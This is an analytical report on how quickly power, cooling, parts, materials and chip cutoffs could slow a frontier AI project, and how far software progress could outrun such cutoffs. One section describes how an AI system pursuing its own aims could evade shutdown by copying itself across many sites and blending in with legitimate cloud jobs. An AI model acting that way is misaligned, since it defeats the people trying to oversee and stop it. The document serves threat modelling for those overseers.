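All these rates come from operators who could order replacements and call the manufacturer. A wider cutoff would raise the losses, and losing the staff who reset chips after errors would have the quickest effect. On Delta, the average A100 had a critical error about every four weeks and the average H100 about every seven weeks. The errors clustered on the same chips, and faulty user programs caused some of them, so Delta would not have lost all its chips that fast. But without anyone to reset them, undamaged chips would have gone out of use within months. Administrators can do most resets from a keyboard, and Meta has automated much of the work. A company or state programme that kept its own staff would avoid this problem. An AI system pursuing its own aims could probably handle the software side, but it would need people or robots to remove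 a dead board.

Losing the manufacturer's support would matter most for equipment installed just before the cutoff, because an older fleet would already have had most of its bugs fixed. In the later Meta job, a firmware bug made storage drives refuse to write, and a lasting fix for that kind of bug normally comes in an update from the maker. NVIDIA's driver updates seem to have cured some of the faults on Delta's chips. Users can sometimes work around a defect themselves, as when Amazon advised customers to turn off the A100's housekeeping processor.

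Spare parts are more of a nuisance than a chokepoint. Network switches and cables caused 36 interruptions in the later Meta job and drives caused 30, but many companies make these things, and outsiders would struggle to keep them all from selling. The project could also take parts from its own broken machines. Let $s_i$ be the fraction of parts of type $i$ that still work, and $n_i$ the number of them in a server. If technicians never move a part, the fraction of servers with everything intact is

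$$\prod_i s_i^{\,n_i},$$

provided that failures are independent. If they can move any part to any server, the fraction rises to the smallest $s_i$. For a server with eight GPUs that fail at 9% a year, and nothing else that breaks, scavenging raises the share of complete servers after one year from 47% to 91%. After three years it raises the share from 10% to 75%. A server with seven good chips can still do useful work, so the real gain is smaller, but a project with competent technicians could offset much of the loss of spares.

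Scavenged parts can't repair the GPU itself. High-bandwidth memory caused 155 of the 678 interruptions in the later Meta job, more than anything else, and a technician can't move a good memory stack from one dead chip to another without something like a packaging plant. Parts from one generation often don't fit the next, so a project with a single large fleet has more to scavenge than one with several small fleets of different generations.

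A project short of chips would also be tempted to keep using suspect ones. Some faulty chips return wrong numbers without stopping, and *LLM-PRISM* cites Google's estimate that this happened every week or two during Gemini training. Salpekar and colleagues describe one case in which 32 of a model's two trillion parameters jumped to enormous values. Investigating such faults took several hours to several days. The project could keep its most reliable chips for training and use the suspect ones for work where an error spoils only one answer.

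The failures would disrupt very large training runs first. At 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes, and a full restart takes up to 10 minutes, which leaves 44% of the time for training. They raised this to 80% by letting the healthy groups of chips keep training while the broken group recovered. A project whose hardware was getting less reliable could use the same method, or train on fewer chips at a time.

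## How quickly do cutoffs of power, parts and materials take effect?

Installed chips would probably keep working through a cutoff lasting months, so a cutoff can work quickly only if it removes something the chips need while running. The table compares ten inputs. Nobody has publicly tried to stop a leading AI project this way, so the times for data centres are rough estimates from how operators usually build them. The times for chip factories draw on disruptions in 2025 and 2026, except the one for lithography servicing, which is a guess.

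| Input | Buffer | Binding time | Who could cut it | What it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rented computing | None | Seconds to minutes | Cloud company, or a government that orders it to | Today's computing |
| Network links | Other cables, satellites | Seconds | Telecoms carriers, the site's government | Service to users and work across sites |
| Grid power | Batteries (minutes), diesel (a few days), on-site gas (while it flows) | Seconds to days | Utility, grid operator, the site's government | Today's computing |
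| Cooling | Water in pipes and tanks | Minutes if pumps stop, hours to days if only the water supply does | Site operator, water utility | Today's computing |
| Fuel for on-site generators | Diesel tanks, usually no stored gas | Minutes to hours for gas, days for diesel | Pipeline operators, fuel suppliers | Today's computing |
| Spare parts | Stock on the shelf, parts from broken machines | Months to years | Manufacturers, distributors | Wears down today's computing |
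| Transformers | Those already installed | Years, unless one fails | Manufacturers, exporting governments | Tomorrow's growth |
| Fab chemicals and gases | Stocks, recycling, other sellers | One to six months at the factory | Producers, exporting governments | Tomorrow's growth |
| Servicing of lithography machines | Local engineers and parts | Weeks to months at the factory | ASML, the Dutch government | Tomorrow's growth |
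| New chips | All the chips already installed | A year or more | Chip designers, TSMC, memory makers, their governments | Tomorrow's growth |

### Stopping a running data centre

Cutting a site's network connection is as fast as cutting its power but disrupts less. Users and the project's other sites would lose contact with it, but a training run inside one building could continue because its chips exchange data over cables the project controls.

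When the grid fails, batteries power a data centre for the few minutes its diesel generators need to start. The diesel on site then lasts days at most unless trucks deliver more. A litre of diesel yields about 4 kilowatt-hours of electricity, so a site drawing 1 gigawatt would burn about 6 million litres a day, or roughly 200 road tankers' worth. Outsiders could see those deliveries and stop them. Some sites have less backup because an operator can pause a training run and restart it from its last saved copy.

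On-site gas turbines end the dependence on the grid, but unless the site stores gas, they stop soon after the pipeline stops delivering it. This gives the pipeline operator the control that the utility used to have.

Losing cooling gives the least warning. A rack of 72 AI chips gives off about 120 kilowatts of heat, enough to warm a tonne of water by 30°C in about 17 minutes. The rack's own pipes hold far less than a tonne, so if the pumps stop, the chips must slow down or stop almost at once. A site that loses only its water supply can run longer on the water in its tanks.

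Refusing to sell transformers would have little effect on a site that is already running. Large transformers can last for decades and take years to arrive once ordered, so a refusal would mainly delay new sites. But if a transformer failed at a site with no spare, the site could lose much of its power until a replacement arrived.

### Weeks until the car factories stopped

Two disputes in 2025 show how long factories can keep running when a government restricts the supply of a small but necessary part. On 4 April, China began requiring export licences for seven of the 17 rare-earth elements and for the permanent magnets made from them, according to the European Parliament (2025). Carmakers need the magnets for motors and other components.

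By 7 May, less than five weeks after the licences began, Ford had stopped its Chicago plant. Argus Media's *Ford pauses production at Chicago plant* reports that a congressman blamed a shortage of minerals for braking systems, while Ford said it had brought planned downtime forward by a week. According to Fortune (2025), Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, confirmed to Bloomberg TV in June that shortages had shut factories, and called the supply "hand-to-mouth". Suzuki stopped making most versions of its Swift on 26 May, just over seven weeks after the licences began. Suzuki cited only a parts shortage, but two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the Chinese curbs were to blame (*Suzuki halted Swift production due to China's rare earth curbs, say sources*, 2025).

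A factory's survival time depends on more than the size of its stock. Suppose it holds enough for $S$ weeks of normal purchases, loses a fraction $f$ of its supply, and makes up a fraction $g$ by finding other sellers, recycling or using less. The stock then lasts

$$t = \frac{S}{f-g}$$

weeks, or indefinitely if $g$ is at least as large as $f$. According to *China's rare earths are flowing again, but not freely*, Chinese magnet exports fell by roughly 75%. If that fall reached every buyer equally and nobody found substitutes, Ford's stoppage would imply a stock of about three and a half weeks and Suzuki's about five and a half. The fall can't have been so even, though, since Volkswagen described its supply as stable and Stellantis had dealt with its immediate problems.

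China also relented before most factories ran out. The European car-parts association CLEPA said in *Progress in export license processing* that 50–60% of licences had been granted, and thought the short-term disruption was largely over. Li (2025) reports in *EU share of China's rare earth magnet shipments jumps in June* that China's magnet exports recovered to 3,188 tonnes in June.

The second dispute moved faster. Nexperia, a Dutch company with a Chinese owner, makes simple, cheap chips in Europe and sends them to China for finishing. The Dutch government took control of it in September 2025, and China answered in October with export controls on the finished chips, according to the German broadcaster DW. On 27 October, less than four weeks after the controls began, Honda halved output at its Ontario plant (Caixin Global, 2025). By the next day it had also suspended production in Mexico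 (De Alba, 2025, *Honda Halts Mexico Production After Losing Nexperia Chip Supply*).

That timing matched what the industry had expected. S&P Global Mobility, a research firm, had estimated that most suppliers' stocks would last to the end of October. Nissan had enough until the first week of November, according to Transport Topics, and Toyota felt little effect. Switching suppliers would have taken longer than running out, since Bloomberg's *Carmakers Push to Secure Chips as China Trade Spat Escalates* (2025) reported that it could take months. China soon promised exemptions, but the shortage still led Honda to plan stoppages in China from 29 December, nine weeks after the first cuts, and in Japan in early January, according to Tom's Hardware's *Honda to temporarily shut down factories in China and Japan*.

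Both cases are a better guide to chip factories than to data centres. A car plant uses up magnets and small chips with every car it makes, just as a chip factory uses up gases and chemicals with every wafer. But seven weeks without new parts would barely affect a data centre.

### Helium and gas in 2026

The 2026 war with Iran also disrupted chipmakers' helium supply. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz in February trapped about a third of the world's helium. In March, Iranian strikes hit Ras Laffan, the Qatari plant that produces it, and Qatar expects restoring full operation to take at least three years, according to CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think*. Chip factories use helium to carry heat away from wafers and to keep machines clean and stable. At Polar Semiconductor in Minnesota, 40% to 50% of the machines need it, and the company's president told CBS News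 that the whole plant would have to close without it (*Helium in short supply as Iran war continues, with spot prices tripling*).

Tom's Hardware relayed a consultant's estimate that chipmakers can store about six weeks' supply of helium, and reported that Qatar provided 64.7% of South Korea's helium imports in 2025. If nothing had replaced Qatar's share, a six-week stock would have run out after just over nine weeks. But according to TechInsights' *The Chip Insider*, the limited stocks that Samsung and SK Hynix had reported did not appear to be a problem ten weeks into the disruption. In Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026), published more than eight months after the strait closed, the chemist Sophia Hayes still hadn't heard of any company shutting a plant.

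This may be partly because the stocks held more than six weeks' supply. Firstpost reports that suppliers estimate Samsung's and SK Hynix's stocks at four to six months. TSMC also recycles 80% to 90% of the helium it uses, according to TechInsights, so a stock equal to six weeks of its total use would last 30 to 60 weeks without deliveries.

The other part is that Americans sold them more helium. US helium exports rose by 70% after the war began. Wang (2026), in *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*, found that the disruption in Qatar and a temporary Chinese export ban had made the United States those three countries' main source of helium and other noble gases. Spot prices tripled, and chipmakers could afford the increase more easily than most buyers. Deliveries to the University of Chicago laboratory that CBS News visited were cut to half of what it had used the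 previous year.

It is unclear how much Taiwan relied on Qatari helium before the shortage. *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026) puts Qatar's share of Taiwan's rare-gas imports at nearly 88% in 2025, while Firstpost puts its share of helium alone at about 30%. If the helium share was also close to 88%, Taiwan's chipmakers replaced most of their supply within months and kept working.

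Taiwan's electricity seemed even more vulnerable. Gas generated nearly 48% of it in 2025, a third of the liquefied gas came from Qatar, and the island stores only 11 days' supply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Iran war tests Taiwan's energy resilience*. TSMC uses almost 10% of Taiwan's electricity. The government bought replacement cargoes, and domestic supply was still stable in late July as the fighting spread to the Red Sea, according to Chuang (2026), in *Taiwan accelerates winter energy preparations as Middle East conflict raises supply risk*.

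These results do not show that a deliberate materials cutoff would fail, because nobody was trying to cut off TSMC's supplies and every seller outside the Gulf had a reason to help. If the United States and the other producers had also refused to sell, $g$ would have been close to zero and the stocks would have run down as the formula predicts. But this would have stopped production of almost every advanced chip in the world to slow one project, and that project might have been the last affected. Tom's Hardware cites a Bloomberg analyst, Michael Deng, who expected chipmakers short of helium to favour AI chips because those earn the most.

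Closing a chip plant wouldn't stop deliveries immediately. Chips that had already left the plant would still go through packaging, testing and server assembly, so racks could keep arriving for weeks or months. ASML could also stop servicing its machines, but no public case shows how long an EUV machine would run without servicing.

### Chip controls on China since 2022

American controls on chip sales to China are the longest test of the slowest cutoff in the table. *Blocking China's Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security*, by Gregory Allen of the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that China planned to buy American AI chips while it learned to make its own. The October 2022 rules targeted both parts of that plan by restricting exports of advanced chips and the machines that make them. At the time, China depended almost entirely on American AI chips. Georgetown University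 researchers examined 21,088 Chinese military contracts from 2020, and every AI chip purchase they found specified an American product.

The rules were never a complete cutoff, because they still allowed sales of chips below certain performance limits. NVIDIA responded with the H800, an H100 with slower links between chips, and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek reported using 2,048 of them to train its V3 model in late 2024. Its engineers worked around the slow links by reserving 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for managing communication. The workaround took up about 15% of each chip's units and a good deal of skilled labour, but the training run still succeeded. The US government later restricted the H800 and then the weaker H20, which made China's own chips more important.

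Allen thought Chinese chip designers were perhaps a year behind NVIDIA when the rules arrived, but that Chinese makers of chip machinery were more than 15 years behind the American state of the art. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands sell nearly 90% of that machinery, and he argued that China could spend a trillion dollars trying to replace it and still fail. By June 2025 the controls' effect was contested, according to *How AI Chips Became a Tool of Global Power* (2025), from the Dutch research institute Clingendael. The paper cited claims that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, had already produced 5-nanometre circuits, which would be very difficult without Western tools if Allen was right.

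SMIC can evidently make some advanced chips, but making them in large numbers is harder. Most of the chips it sells are much simpler than AI processors, and the memory maker CXMT does not yet appear in the figures for high-bandwidth memory. Chinese chips have therefore only partly replaced imports.

Chinese laboratories have stayed fairly close despite the controls. Epoch AI estimated at the start of 2026 that their models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. The front-runners later that year were still American-owned. The controls' share of the lag is uncertain, because American companies also had more money and an earlier start, and nobody can observe how Chinese laboratories would have done with free access to chips. The controls have probably slowed Chinese progress over the past four years but haven't stopped it.

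### Who controls the fast cutoffs

Whoever governs the place where a project's chips are controls nearly all the quick ways to stop it, while foreign suppliers mostly control things that affect its growth. In the earlier example, outsiders had seven months left after noticing and agreeing. Refusing to supply helium might have closed chip factories in that time but left the project running.

Control over electricity gives Washington and the state governments far more immediate leverage over an American company than the Netherlands, Taiwan or South Korea have. They would have to cut power at several sites, since a large company's computing is spread over many data centres and a project can move urgent work to whichever ones still have power. Against a government-run programme, foreign governments have only the slow cutoffs of parts and materials unless they are willing to use sabotage.

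Imported fuel is the main exception. Taiwan stores only 11 days of gas, so its foreign suppliers could cut it off quickly if they acted together, whereas the United States produces its own. If a project puts data centres in a country that depends on imported fuel, or rents computing abroad, foreign governments can quickly shut down part of the project.

### When the system has copied itself

An AI system pursuing its own aims could escape these cutoffs by running copies in many places. Whoever controls one of those places can cut the power in seconds, but only after learning that a copy is there. A copy running in a rented account may look like any other customer's work.

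If a system has copies at $n$ sites and searchers find each with probability $p$, independently of the others, they find all of them with probability $p^n$. With 20 sites and a 95% chance at each, the chance of finding them all is about 36%. A surviving copy could spread again, so the searchers would need to find every copy quickly and cut them all off at nearly the same time.

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper, Vermeer (2025) asks whether the United States could instead act alone, at short notice and everywhere at once. He considers electromagnetic pulses, an internet shutdown, and specialised AI programs that would compete with the rogue system or remove it. He finds none likely to be reliable. The pulses could cripple power grids that people also need, and other nuclear powers might mistake them for the start of an attack. An internet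 shutdown would severely damage ordinary life and at best contain the system. The AI programs are speculative and might themselves escape control.

Vermeer deliberately leaves local measures out of his assessment, and he thinks cutting power to a data centre or a region would probably be better whenever officials can identify the targets. He also assumes an extreme scenario, in which the AI is spread across the world and can survive without people to maintain its machines. A less capable system would still need people for power and repairs.

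Today's best models are also so large that copies could run at full ability only on servers with many AI chips. Since five companies own most of the AI computing power that Epoch AI could trace, a search of their data centres would cover most of the likely hosts. The companies would need a way to recognise the system among millions of legitimate jobs and an agreement about who may order a shutdown. Vermeer recommends agreeing on these plans before a crisis.

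## How far could capability grow while a chip cutoff takes hold?

A project that loses access to new chips still has nearly all its existing ones, and its researchers go on improving the software that runs on them. Its capability can therefore rise while its stock of chips shrinks. If capability rises fast enough, the rest of the world could lose its leverage before the shortage does the project much harm.

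### More from fewer chips

Effective compute is installed compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it. A project that learns to train last year's best model with a third of the computing has tripled its effective compute without buying anything. Suppose it starts with $K_0$ chips, loses a fraction $d$ of them each year and multiplies its software efficiency by $g$ each year. After $t$ years it has

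$$E_t = K_0\,(1-d)^t\,g^t .$$

If a project under a cutoff loses 9% of its chips a year, the somewhat high rate implied by Meta's Llama 3 training run, and its software becomes three times as efficient each year, its effective compute grows by $0.91 \times 3 \approx 2.7$ times a year and doubles in about 8 months. Without a cutoff, the project would also be buying chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's AI chips multiply by about 3.3 each year. If the project's chips triple each year and none fail, the same software gain makes effective compute grow ninefold a year and double in just under 4 months. On these assumptions, effective compute still grows under a cutoff, but much more slowly.

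| Annual software gain | Yearly growth under a chip cutoff | Doubling time | Yearly growth if chips triple | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.8× | 14 months | 6× | 4.6 months |
| 3× | 2.7× | 8 months | 9× | 3.8 months |
| 10× | 9.1× | 3.8 months | 30× | 2.4 months |
| 50× | 46× | 2.2 months | 150× | 1.7 months |

The software gain matters far more than the loss rate. If software improves threefold a year, raising the annual loss from 3% to 20% lengthens the doubling time of effective compute only from about 8 months to 9.5. If it improves tenfold a year, a project under a cutoff grows as fast as one with a threefold gain and unrestricted access to chips. At a 9% loss rate, effective compute would shrink only if software improved by less than about 10% a year.

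In the earlier example, a chip refusal took 24 months to constrain the project. In that time, a project with a threefold gain would multiply its effective compute by more than seven, compared with 81 if chips had kept arriving.

The cutoff's larger effect is to let rivals that can still buy chips catch up. After one year the project has 30% of the effective compute it would otherwise have had, and after two years 9%. A rival that starts seven months behind, improves its software just as fast and keeps tripling its chips each year would draw level in about 13 months. If both improved their software tenfold a year, catching up would take about 20 months, because a seven-month lead would then be a larger gap in effective compute.

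### Why estimates of software progress disagree

Nobody knows the software gain precisely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) collects estimates for pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of general data. Their ranges run from about 1.1 to 300 times a year. Two of the central estimates are threefold, including one by Whitfill and colleagues. The main method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts the results of many tests on a single scale, gives sixfold. Anson Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI essay, guesses tenfold when all stages of training are included, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

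*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates algorithmic progress from the falling price of running models that reach a given test score. After removing the effects of cheaper hardware and competition, it also finds an improvement of about threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares that result with Epoch AI's older estimate and a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and all three are roughly three to four times a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a much higher estimate of 60 times a year.

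Part of the gap arises because the estimates measure different things. For each level of capability, MIRI finds the successive models that reached it with the least training compute so far and tracks how fast that requirement falls. This mostly describes followers catching up, which they can do partly through distillation, where a small model learns from a larger one's output. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's ability with 3% of the training compute. But distillation can't take a leader past its own best model. A leading project under a chip cutoff should therefore expect software gains nearer the lower figures, while its rivals may see gains nearer the higher ones.

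The data are also thin, because companies rarely publish how much compute they used to train a model. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used around five times less training compute. Annualising that one comparison gives $5^{12}$, an efficiency gain of 244 million times a year. Fitting a statistical model avoids such absurd results but requires assumptions. One of Ho's papers assumed that every company had equally good software at any given date, and Parker Whitfill replied that this could have made the estimated growth rate as much as nine times too high.

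Companies can also tune models to do well on the tests that researchers use, which inflates the estimates. But the estimates are too low in another respect, because they capture little of post-training, the later stage that teaches models to reason and use tools, where much of the recent improvement has happened.

### From effective compute to capability

Outsiders care about what the project can do, and effective compute is only an input to that. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tracks their time horizons, meaning the length of the tasks they can complete 50% of the time. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that these had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months since 2019. The UK AI Security Institute later put the doubling time at 4.2 months at an 80% success rate. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) reports that he and his co-author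 Eli Lifland had shortened their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months.

*The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, a newsletter explainer written when the longest measured horizon was 12 hours, notes that this was already close to the most METR could measure. Longer tasks are expensive to build and check, so the newest values are the least reliable.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many tests instead. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index in September 2026 with 166 points, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence that capability growth had accelerated on three of four measures, and attributes this to models that reason before answering.

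The index has risen in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute, so growth in compute can be roughly converted into index points. Cunningham and colleagues take the slope to be about 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm. Ninefold yearly growth in effective compute should then add $6.5 \times \ln 9 \approx 14$ points a year, which is about what Epoch AI has measured since September 2024. Under the cutoff, 2.7-fold yearly growth should add about 6.5 points a year, or 13 over two years. That is a little less than the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, one of its 2026 models. If task length also keeps pace with effective compute, it would double about every eight months under the cutoff instead of every four.

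A system whose time horizon grows from 16 hours to 32 can finish, about half the time, a task that takes a person four working days, up from two. This does not double its power, and it has no more money, hardware or weapons than before. A plan that needed ten such tasks in a row would succeed about once in a thousand attempts if the system could not repair its failures.

The tests also use tasks whose answers a computer can check. A reviewer on the programming blog emptysqua.re expects models to complete half of the month-long tasks of this kind within five years, but points out that in real work it is often unclear what counts as correct. A project trying to outmanoeuvre governments would mostly face tasks where this is unclear.

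Power can also grow faster than the length of tasks a system can complete. A small improvement might be enough for a system to break into networks that had always kept it out. Outsiders therefore can't infer much about how long they have to act from a capability's doubling time, unless they know which capability the project lacks.

### Does better software need more chips?

The formula assumes that software keeps improving at its old pace after the chips stop coming. That is doubtful, since all the evidence on software progress comes from years when compute was growing quickly.

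Some improvements bring large gains only at scale. The paper *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. In Epoch AI's account, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in training runs of $10^{15}$ operations and 26 times as efficient at $3 \times 10^{16}$. Extrapolating to $10^{23}$ operations, about the size of recent large runs in that study, gives an advantage of more than 20,000 times. Most of that advantage comes from two changes, the Transformer itself and a better balance between model size and training data. The "software progress" that companies measured may therefore have come largely from using a few good ideas on ever more chips.

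Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme version of this. Let capability be

$$C = \min(A, T)\cdot T ,$$

where $A$ is the quality of the algorithms and $T$ is training compute. Better algorithms help only while $A$ is below $T$. If $T$ stops growing, capability can rise no further than $T^2$, however clever the researchers are. The compute-slowdown model of Whitfill and colleagues also implies that a project whose compute stopped growing would stop improving, but they designed it to forecast slowdowns and not a complete stop.

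There are good reasons to doubt that progress would stop. The Transformer experiments went up to only $10^{18}$ operations, so the 20,000-fold figure extrapolates the trend by five orders of magnitude. Ho notes that capabilities improved in the year before his essay without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data are a more plausible explanation than scale. Cunningham and colleagues say researchers may have found large-scale algorithms because they were looking for them. A company with plenty of chips has little reason to look for ways to use fewer. If a cutoff forced it to, its researchers might find algorithms that suit small training runs, as university laboratories already try to do.

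Chips also limit how many experiments researchers can run. Epoch AI estimated that in 2024 OpenAI spent about 10% of its research compute on final training runs and the rest on experiments. Under a cutoff, experiments would compete for chips with training, paying customers and any AI systems doing research. The project could shift chips from customers to research, but it would give up much of its income. If customers had been using half the chips, moving them all to research would double research compute, but the project could do this only once.

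### A software intelligence explosion

A software intelligence explosion could let capability grow much further while a chip cutoff takes hold. Better software would make the AIs doing research more capable or more numerous, and they would then improve the software again.

What happens then depends on the returns to software research, $r$. If doubling the total research effort ever spent doubles software efficiency, $r$ is 1. If it quadruples efficiency, $r$ is 2. Suppose AI does all the research and its effort grows in step with software efficiency. Each doubling of efficiency then takes

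$$2^{\,1/r\,-\,1}$$

times as long as the one before. If $r$ is above 1 the doublings come faster and faster, and if it is below 1 they slow down. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, conclude that the feedback could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates that AI able to fully automate AI research would at first speed up software progress by between 2 and 32 times relative to 2020–2024, with a median of 8. It estimates that $r$ is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and gives about a 60% chance that progress would then accelerate further.

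At eight times the old threefold pace, the first doubling would take about a month. With $r = 1.2$, ten doublings would take a little over six months and make the software about 1,000 times as efficient. With $r = 0.4$, four doublings would take almost three years. Depending on $r$ alone, a cutoff could come far too late or with years to spare. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* also allows for a limit to how far software can improve, which would eventually end the acceleration. One commenter on the paper worried that readers would mistake its formal presentation for firm evidence.

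The main objection is that research needs computing for experiments, and that extra researchers cannot replace it. Economists often describe two inputs that are hard to substitute with the formula

$$S = \left[\alpha K^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho} .$$

Here $S$ is the pace of software progress, $K$ is compute for experiments, $L$ is research labour and $\alpha$ is the weight on compute. A negative $\rho$ means that each input is of limited use without the other. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers the case $\rho = -0.2$, where unlimited superhuman AI researchers could raise the pace only about 30-fold. The formula gives a ceiling of $2^5 = 32$ when both inputs have equal weight.

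A ceiling of 30 would still let software efficiency double about every eight days at first, so under this version of the objection the explosion would be limited but not prevented. A somewhat more negative $\rho$ lowers the ceiling sharply, to only 4 at $-0.5$ with equal weights. According to Epoch AI, nobody has a good estimate of $\rho$ for AI research. More efficient software would also loosen the limit by letting the project run more experiments of a given size on the same chips, though this would help less with ideas whose value shows only at full scale.

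Labour might also be a bottleneck, even when there is plenty of it. In a report listed in Epoch AI's collection on software progress, the economist Phil Trammell argues that millions of AI researchers would have to divide up their work, coordinate it and combine the results. This could hold progress back even after AI had automated all the research.

Ho is slightly sceptical of an explosion and thinks it less likely than he did before studying the matter. Existing estimates of $r$ assume threefold software progress, and his tenfold figure would raise them, which favours an explosion. But those estimates also attribute to researchers some gains that came from larger training runs, which overstates $r$. He still gives about a 15% chance to software improving 100,000-fold in a year.

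### How close is the feedback loop to sustaining itself?

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would accelerate with no growth in staff or chips, which is the question a chip cutoff raises. They multiply the return to research by the extra research effort that each point on Epoch AI's index brings and by the number of points that better algorithms add. If the product is above 1, progress accelerates by itself. They set the return to research at about 1 and the points from better algorithms at 6.5, so progress accelerates if each point brings more than about 15% ($1/6.5$) extra research effort.

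Anthropic's staff estimated that its AI made them about four times as productive. The uplift was probably close to zero in February 2025, so spreading the fourfold increase over the 16 points gained since then gives about 9% per point. The researchers think the fourfold figure is too high, so the true gain per point is probably lower. They expect it to rise as models improve, and don't rule out that it will cross the threshold soon.

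A simplified version of their model shows what this means under a cutoff. Let software efficiency $A$ be 1 when the chips stop arriving, and let

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = g_0 A^{\beta},$$

where $g_0 = \ln 3$ reproduces the old threefold pace at the start and $\beta$ is the strength of the feedback loop. At 9% per point, $\beta$ is about 0.6. The table assumes that staff numbers stay constant, that doubling research effort doubles the speed of discovery, and, in the last column only, that 9% of chips fail each year.

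| Feedback strength $\beta$ | Software after 1 year | Software after 2 years | Effective compute after 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (AI gives no help) | 2.1× | 3.2× | 2.6× |
| 0.6 (about the 9% estimate) | 2.5× | 4.8× | 4.0× |
| 1 (the threshold) | 3× | 9× | 7.5× |
| 1.2 | 3.5× | 18× | 15× |

The steady threefold gain in the first formula is therefore the borderline case, in which AI's help exactly offsets the growing difficulty of finding improvements. On the 9% estimate, the project would get about half as far in two years. Even without AI's help, its effective compute would more than double in that time, unless the new algorithms needed larger training runs to work.

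*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model in which the speed of progress doesn't reliably show whether AI self-improvement has become self-sustaining. A system can pass that threshold before progress visibly accelerates, and progress can be very fast without the system passing it. Improvements that companies share can also make progress self-sustaining across the whole field when it isn't at any single company. A project under a chip cutoff could still read its rivals' papers, so it might keep benefiting from the field's progress.

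### What the companies' own research shows

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) includes an index of how much AI research AI itself does. Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI R&D work, up from under 1% in February (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). "Leads" means that Claude does the work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work.

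Even if AI leads a quarter of the work, research may not get much faster if the rest still waits for people. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version of that report, which gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the overall figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

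METR then spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic. The resulting *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the most direct evidence so far, concludes that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

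The estimated doubling depends on the method used to calculate it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times across ways of analysing the tests, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that Anthropic's public models alone could support the view that the pace hasn't changed apart from one jump. The acceleration is clear only when the unreleased models are included, and outsiders cannot check those. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that the details could show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

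Staff estimates suggest a much larger effect. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using the best internal model estimate they are about 12 times as productive, double their estimate from a few months earlier. METR treats such polls as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in an earlier risk report, citing the survey's small sample, its framing, and people's poor judgement of how much AI speeds them up. Writing code 12 times as fast may also speed up research by much less, because researchers still have to wait for experiments to finish.

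Direct tests of how well AI does AI research have had mixed results. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an AI safety project in which nine AI agents closed 97% of a performance gap for about $18,000 of compute, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week. On harder choices, such as what to try next in a real research session, Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025, and by April a newer model beat the human's judgement 64% of the time. But Cunningham and colleagues report a METR experiment on speeding up the training of a small language model, in which AI agents found cheap improvements quickly, then levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Money spent on human researchers kept producing improvements.

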